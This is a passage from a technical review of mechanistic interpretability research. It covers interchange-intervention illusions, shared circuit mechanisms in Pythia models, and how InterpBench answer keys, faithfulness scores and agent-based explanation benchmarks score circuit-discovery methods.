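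The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new data. An algorithm that only copies the first vector stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. In the indirect-object task, the learned map also failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training, so testing on new names is a useful safeguard. Restricting the search to rotations also seems to help, but according to the paper there is no principled reason to think that networks store everything linearly.

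IIT and SIIT avoid this problem because their swaps don't use a learned map. The problem returns if someone later uses a flexible map to search inside a planted component, since success could then come from the map.

### Dormant pathways

Even a swap along a single direction can create an effect that the network doesn't normally have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output ignores the first unit. The second unit is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0. For base 1 and source 5:

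| What the swap changes | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| First unit | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Second unit | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Equal mixture of the first and second | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the swap moves the activation along a diagonal between the first two units. Of these two, only the first differs between the runs, but the diagonal spreads the difference over both. The second unit becomes 2, a value it never has on ordinary inputs, and this changes the output to 5. The result is the same as for the third unit, which normally carries x.

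Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. Using DAS, they searched an MLP between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers for a direction that carries the order of the two names. Swapping along this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. But at least three quarters of the dimensions inside this MLP can't affect its output. When they removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, the reduction was only 13.5%, and swapping the whole MLP slightly increased the logit difference. Swapping along a direction in the residual stream was much more effective. It changed the model's choice of name 74.8% of the time, and removing the part of the direction that the name movers can't read made little difference.

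In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion, because it is a fact about how the network represents information. They also argue that the test would reject the third unit in the toy network. Part of that unit's direction also has no effect on the output, and removing that part makes the swap give 1.8 instead of 5.

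This calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter, whereas Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to its full length. Rescaling brings the output back to 5, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the failure worse. It also does this for the diagonal. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this network, because both lose most of their effect without rescaling and neither does with it. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer would exchange the directions' roles.

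The evidence from GPT-2 is stronger, though Wu and colleagues dispute that too. Swapping along the MLP direction changed the model's choice only 4.2% of the time, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply, in effect, that a 46.7% shift from one component is large, since several components usually contribute to a behavior. Their experiments on factual recall are harder to dismiss. Swapping along a single direction could change a model's answer about where the Eiffel Tower is, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's inactive part, and swapping the whole MLP did almost nothing.

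That last comparison can be used to check any direction found inside a component. If the network normally uses the information in that direction, swapping the whole component should usually have an effect too, except when the component has two parts that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that such cancellation is possible but think it unlikely in so many MLPs.

### Many circuits, possibly one mechanism

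A network in which several valid circuits are found may still have only one mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a token from earlier in the sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should continue with "D". They divided the vocabulary into four bands by token frequency in the models' training data, and added a control set with a natural mixture of tokens. They ran the pruning method ACDC three times for each model on each of the five token sets, which gave 75 circuits.

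The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. These structural differences do not by themselves show that the models process rare words differently. Connections found for only one frequency band also helped with the others, and activations from one band could replace those from another. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core that most bands shared was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits, so a difference in structure between two circuits need not come from token frequency.

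To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for copying and recall, and the tests detected the difference in all six.

The result also depended on how they evaluated a circuit. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept all the outgoing connections of every component that sends information within the circuit than when they kept only the connections ACDC had selected. Keeping the extra connections therefore hid how much the circuits differed.

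This is good evidence that circuits with different connections can belong to one mechanism. It can't rule out small differences, because the tests could reliably detect only an accuracy advantage of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The tests also didn't cover token positions or features inside a component. Méloux and colleagues' 85 circuits may also have a common core, which would be easy to check. Finding one wouldn't establish what it computes, because a single circuit can have many interpretations.

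Another way to choose between circuits is to intervene more forcefully, but this doesn't always help. In a toy experiment, two subcircuits reproduced the full network's answers equally well, even on noisy and unusual inputs. The experimenters then changed the activations of individual neurons, using either values from the normal range or extreme ones:

| Neurons changed | Normal values | Extreme values |
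|---|---|---|
| Inside the subcircuit | One subcircuit predicted the full network's response slightly better | Most subcircuits passed |
| Outside the subcircuit | Both passed | All subcircuits failed |

Extreme values inside the circuit were probably uninformative because the neurons' activation function flattens out, making all large values look alike. Outside the circuit, extreme values revealed influences that normal values had missed, but these were evidence against both candidates. Only the mild intervention inside the circuit distinguished the two, and the difference was small. A strictly trained network could also fail the extreme test, just as zeroing a single free component changed the answers of some InterpBench models.

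## Using these networks as answer keys

Researchers build these networks mainly to score interpretability methods. A benchmark compares what a method finds with a reference circuit. The reference circuit counts as correct even where the network departs from it.

### How errors in the key affect a score

Suppose the key lists 10 edges. The network uses 8 of them, plus 2 that aren't on the list. Precision is the share of a method's reported edges that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct edges that it reports. The table gives both, first judged by the key and then by what the network really uses:

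| What the method reports | Precision, by the key | Recall, by the key | Precision, by the network | Recall, by the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 edges the network uses | 80% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| The 10 edges in the key | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Only the 8 edges on both lists | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |

The method in the first row makes no mistakes about the network, but it scores lower against the key than the method in the last row, which misses two edges the network uses. Someone could get a perfect score by copying the edges from the source program without looking at the network.

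Many discovery methods score each edge and let the user choose the cut-off. Benchmarks for these methods often report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the key scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it, with ties counted as half. If the network in the example has 50 possible edges, a method that scores the 10 used edges 1 and all others 0 has an AUC of only 0.875.

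Errors in a key can change the ranking of methods because they can lower some methods' scores more than others. For example, only methods that use zero ablation would lose marks for reporting the constant contributions that strict training allows.

### The 2024 comparison of discovery methods

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 main InterpBench models and compared their AUCs for edges:

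- ACDC prunes edges that have little effect on the output.
- Subnetwork probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn which components it can switch off.
- Edgewise SP does the same for edges.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate how much swapping each edge would change the output.
- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-ig) averages the gradients at several points between the two runs.

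ACDC and EAP-ig did best, with no statistically significant difference between them, and regular EAP did poorly. ACDC beat SP (p ≈ 0.0004), and a randomly chosen ACDC result was better than a randomly chosen SP result about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found no significant difference between ACDC and SP.

The gradients in these models were very small, which may have penalised SP and EAP. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this could come from training until both intervention scores reached 100%. A constructed example shows how a small gradient can mislead EAP. Suppose an edge carries a signal a, which is 0 in one run and 1 in the other, and the output is a smooth step:

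$$f(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-20(a-0.5)}}$$

Swapping the signal changes the output from almost 0 to almost 1. But the gradient at a = 0 is only about 0.0009, so EAP would estimate an effect of about 0.0009. Averaging the gradient at ten evenly spaced points from 0.05 to 0.95 gives 0.998, which is very close to the true effect. This may be why EAP-ig did well on the same models. If so, the ranking partly reflects how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks, and EAP might do relatively better on a network with larger gradients.

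The scoring also hid errors inside heads, because a method that found only a head's queries, keys or values got credit for the whole head. In Case 33, where a single MLP can do the whole task, every method except EAP outperformed ACDC. Gupta and colleagues leave explaining this to future work.

### Are the missed edges real?

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a method called CircuitLasso on the same 16 models and the indirect-object model. CircuitLasso records the network's activations on many inputs and uses linear regression to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components. A penalty pushes weak coefficients to zero, and the remaining ones become edges. The method never intervenes on the network, so it can't distinguish a component that affects a later one from a component that only varies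 with it. Yin and colleagues therefore don't interpret the coefficients as exact causal effects.

They counted the edges each method missed and the extra edges it reported. These are the averages for the 16 models, with a last row for a method that reports nothing:

| Method | Missed edges per model | Extra edges per model | Missed edges as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 2.2 | 0.85 | 72% |
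| EAP-ig | 1.65 | 0.54 | 75% |
| CircuitLasso | 1.90 | 0.44 | 81% |
| No edges at all | 3.3 | 0 | 100% |

CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP-ig and took a third of the time, averaging 16.3 seconds per model compared with 49.1 for EAP-ig. But the keys list only 53 edges in total, and EAP-ig missed about half of them, while CircuitLasso missed 57%. EAP made 3.1 errors per model, barely fewer than it would have made by reporting no edges.

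Edges that the network doesn't use, such as those of the apparently idle component in case 8, could explain some of the misses, but probably not most of them. Nine of the keys list only two edges, and EAP-ig made exactly one error on each. One of these is case 33, whose circuit seems to have only one component. If its two edges connect the input to that component and the component to the output, a network that gives correct answers must use both. Exactly one error on each of the nine models looks more like a recurring fault in the method, or a difference between the method's graph and the key's (for instance, in whether the input counts as a node).

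The extra edges are worth checking too, because if different methods add the same edge, the network may really use it. In case 21, which extracts unique tokens, the key lists 8 edges, so at least 3 of EAP-ig's 11 errors must be extra edges. CircuitLasso also made 11 errors, and EAP averaged 13.

A researcher could test each disputed edge by replacing only what the receiving component gets from the sending one with the sender's value on another input. If this never changes the output, the edge is either unused or has a backup, and swapping it together with other edges would help tell which. If swapping an unlisted edge changes the output, the key is incomplete. Strict training doesn't settle which edges the network uses, because it swaps a component's whole output. It gives direct evidence about components, but the AUC and the error counts are about edges, and the key takes its edges from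 the compiled program.

### Turning a list of components into a circuit of edges

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used InterpBench to study how researchers score circuits. Their software keeps or removes individual edges, while InterpBench's own evaluation keeps or removes whole components. They found that, because of this difference, copying the edges listed in the answer key can leave out contributions that the circuit makes when InterpBench runs it.

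If the program uses a head's output only in a later MLP, the answer key lists only the edge from that head to that MLP. But the trained head writes to the residual stream, where all later components can read its output. The head might also supply a constant that the final layer depends on, for example, and zeroing every unlisted edge would remove that constant.

Geng and colleagues therefore kept every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit. This enlarged the circuits, from 30 edges to 587 in task 113 and from 10 to 72 in task 25. They checked that each converted circuit gave the same answers as InterpBench's own version when they replaced all values outside the circuit with values from another input, averages or zeros. In describing the conversion, they name one reference circuit that failed the check, `ioi_next_token`, but give no total for calculating a failure rate. They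 selected the ten largest circuits that passed and had categorical answers.

The conversion makes the circuits run correctly, but it doesn't show which of the added edges matter. Many of the 557 edges added in task 113 could have no effect, so the enlarged circuit would be a poor answer key for scoring edges. Geng and colleagues instead use it as a starting point for making other circuits of the same size.

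They also measured how often each reference circuit gave the same answer as the full network on 100 new inputs, with everything outside the circuit taking its values from another input. Agreement ranged from 97.33% to 100%. This swaps all the free components at once, the test missing for InterpBench. A backup route made entirely of free components should cause disagreements here, so in these ten models such routes can affect very few answers. The test could still miss a route that needs an aligned component to change as well.

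The lowest figure, from task 111, is less impressive than it looks because circuits for that task still agreed with the network 90.19% of the time with three quarters of their edges replaced at random. On eight of the other nine tasks, the same change reduced agreement to between 3% and 11%. The remaining task's circuit was too large relative to its network for that many edges to be replaced.

All ten models come from the later version of the training, which swapped random groups of free components. The result therefore doesn't apply to the 16 original models, most of which made errors when all their free components took average values. It also doesn't cover numerical tasks, where even small shifts in the output count as errors.

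### When the score favours the wrong circuit

Geng and colleagues mainly asked whether a standard faithfulness score picks the better of two circuits with the same number of edges. They made alternatives to each reference circuit by randomly replacing between one edge and three quarters of its edges. They judged a circuit's quality by how well it agreed with the network on the test inputs, always with swapped values outside the circuit. The faithfulness score was the KL divergence between the circuit's outputs and the network's on a separate set of 100 inputs, with swapped values, averages or zeros outside the circuit.

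They call a pair misranked if the circuit with lower agreement gets the better faithfulness score. Pooling their counts for the ten InterpBench tasks gives these rates, along with the median loss in agreement (in percentage points) from choosing the circuit with the better score:

| Values outside the circuit | Reference and altered circuit: misranked | Median loss | Two altered circuits: misranked | Median loss |
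|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped from another input | 2.8% | 0.11 | 3.1% | 0.52 |
| Averages | 4.7% | 0.41 | 6.0% | 1.54 |
| Zeros | 30.5% | 7.15 | 33.2% | 13.67 |

With swapped values, most mistakes involving the reference circuit are near-ties. Each agreement figure comes from 2,700 answers (100 inputs, nine positions and three swaps), so a difference of 0.11 points is about three answers. None of these mistakes lost five points or more, but some choices between altered circuits did, with 1,138 such losses among about 156,000 pairs.

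The results with zeros are much worse. In task 93, the reference circuit agreed with the network on 99.89% of answers. The 30 most heavily altered circuits agreed on about 11% on average, yet all of them got better faithfulness scores than the reference circuit. A plausible cause is that strict training permits constant contributions, and zeroing all the free components removes these contributions all at once. KL divergence also penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a circuit that is usually wrong but with low confidence can score better than one that makes confident errors because of the zeros.

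Part of the gap between the rows comes from the design, because Geng and colleagues define the better circuit by its behaviour with swapped values, which gives an advantage to a score that also uses swapped values. For two altered circuits, a disagreement between the zero test and the swap test doesn't by itself show which is wrong. Task 93 is more convincing because the researchers who trained that network planted the circuit.

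Misranking was more common in published circuits for ordinary language models. With altered circuits and swapped values, the rates were 4.4% to 7.8% on the four tasks tested. These reference circuits also vary more in quality. The one for indirect objects agreed with GPT-2 small on 99% of answers, but a circuit for completing Python documentation agreed with its model on only 34%. On this test, the ten planted circuits are much safer answer keys than the Python documentation circuit.

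Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to the values supplied from outside the circuit, which change the inputs to the components inside it. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs, put back some of the network's original values, and checked whether the score now favoured the better circuit. They tried up to 50 sets of values for each pair, and for 96 pairs found one that also worked on new inputs. This shows that the outside values can decide the ranking. But they only looked for sets that corrected a wrong ranking, and a similar search might find sets that make a correct ranking wrong. They also acknowledge that the restored values may give a circuit information it couldn't have computed itself.

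The 100 pairs came from another experiment, in which Geng and colleagues ran EAP, EAP-ig, ACDC and edgewise SP on all the tasks and cut each resulting circuit to the size of the reference circuit. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits from EAP-ig agreed with the network more often than the reference circuit did, and on the tenth both agreed 100% of the time. On task 111, average agreement was 99.79% for EAP-ig and 97.33% for the reference circuit.

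This resembles the example with 10 edges. The enlarged reference circuit probably contains idle connections, so a method can drop some of them and instead add connections from free components that have a small effect. A score based on overlap with the key would penalise both changes. Higher agreement doesn't prove that EAP-ig found the true mechanism, since different circuits can produce the same answers, but it does mean that departing from the key shouldn't automatically lower a method's score.

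Regular EAP again performed poorly on some of these models. Its circuits averaged 25.82% agreement on task 97 and 59.07% on task 113, where EAP-ig reached 100%. On the other eight tasks, EAP averaged more than 95%. Small gradients could explain the two failures, but Geng and colleagues did not test this.

### Scoring explanations instead of circuits

A benchmark can also test whether a method can explain what each part of a given circuit does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, built from 84 InterpBench models with 163 labelled components in total. An AI agent receives the network, a few example inputs and outputs, and a list of the circuit's components. It must describe each component, assign it one of five tags, and say what task the network performs.

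The labels come from the source program. In frac_prevs, which computes the share of "x" tokens so far, the alignment matches the first MLP with the variable is_x, so Khan and colleagues labelled it an indicator that detects whether a token is "x". They labelled the aligned head in the second layer an aggregator, which combines information from several positions. The other labels are router (copies a token from another position), mapper (transforms one value) and combiner (merges several values).

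They also built an agent, HyVE, that works on one component at a time. It observes the component's activations, proposes a role, and writes and runs code to test the proposal by intervening on the network. If the test refutes the idea, HyVE tries again, up to three times. Khan and colleagues ran it with four language models:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen 3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
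| Correct tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description score, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

In this benchmark, every head is an aggregator or a router, and every MLP is a mapper, a combiner or an indicator. Tagging all heads as aggregators and all MLPs as mappers, without running the network, gives a baseline tag accuracy of 64% (104 of the 163 components). The best result is 15 percentage points above this baseline, and Qwen's is only 3 points above it.

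The task descriptions are weak evidence too, because an agent can often guess the task from the examples. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent. It intervened on the network in only 15 of them and never loaded the network in 4, yet its task descriptions were as accurate as HyVE's.

An agent could also lose marks for describing the trained component correctly. One agent wrote that the head in frac_prevs pays more attention to positions with an "x". Khan and colleagues cited this as a partly correct answer because, in the reference answer, the head attends equally to all positions so far, as it does in the compiled program. They don't report measuring the trained head's attention, and InterpBench's training never directly constrained it.

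The agent's claim could be true to a limited extent. Suppose the head gives each "x" 20% more attention than any other token. If half the tokens are "x", it returns 1.2/2.2, or about 0.545, instead of 0.5. Whatever the share of "x" tokens, the error never exceeds 0.046, which is within InterpBench's tolerance of 0.05. If the head gave each "x" twice as much attention, it would return 0.667 in the same case, and another component would have to correct the answer. Looking at the head's attention pattern would show whether the agent should have lost the mark.

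Their example of a completely wrong answer is harder to defend. The agent described a head as making a "largely non-essential" contribution, while according to the label it counts how often each token has occurred. If that count affects the algorithm's answer, the near-perfect IIA of these models means swapping the head must usually affect the network's answer in the same way. Training is therefore good evidence for a label's description of what information a component supplies, but much weaker evidence for details such as where a head attends or how it encodes a number.

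Khan and colleagues' error analysis covers failed code, incomplete tests and hypotheses that the agent never confirmed. It has no category for labels that don't fit the trained network, so it can't show how often such mismatches occur. Human raters largely agreed with the two language models that judged the answers, but they all compared the descriptions with the same reference labels. Their agreement shows that the judges applied the labels consistently, but it doesn't show whether the labels were correct.

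For a further test, Khan and colleagues took the labels from experiments on the network itself. They studied ten components that Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model, uses or appears to use when it adds three numbers. Removing one of these, an attention head, did not lower accuracy, but removing it after two other heads cut accuracy from 41% to 12%, so they labelled it a backup for carrying the third number. HyVE's first hypothesis, when run with Claude, was that this head was the main route. HyVE refuted this by removing the head, then identified it as a backup.

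Claude described eight of the ten components correctly, and GPT-5.4 got six right. Gemini, which had the highest description score on the InterpBench models, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook activations that only correlated with the answer for causes of it. Ten components from one circuit are too few to tell whether the models' ranking changed because of the labels, the network or chance.
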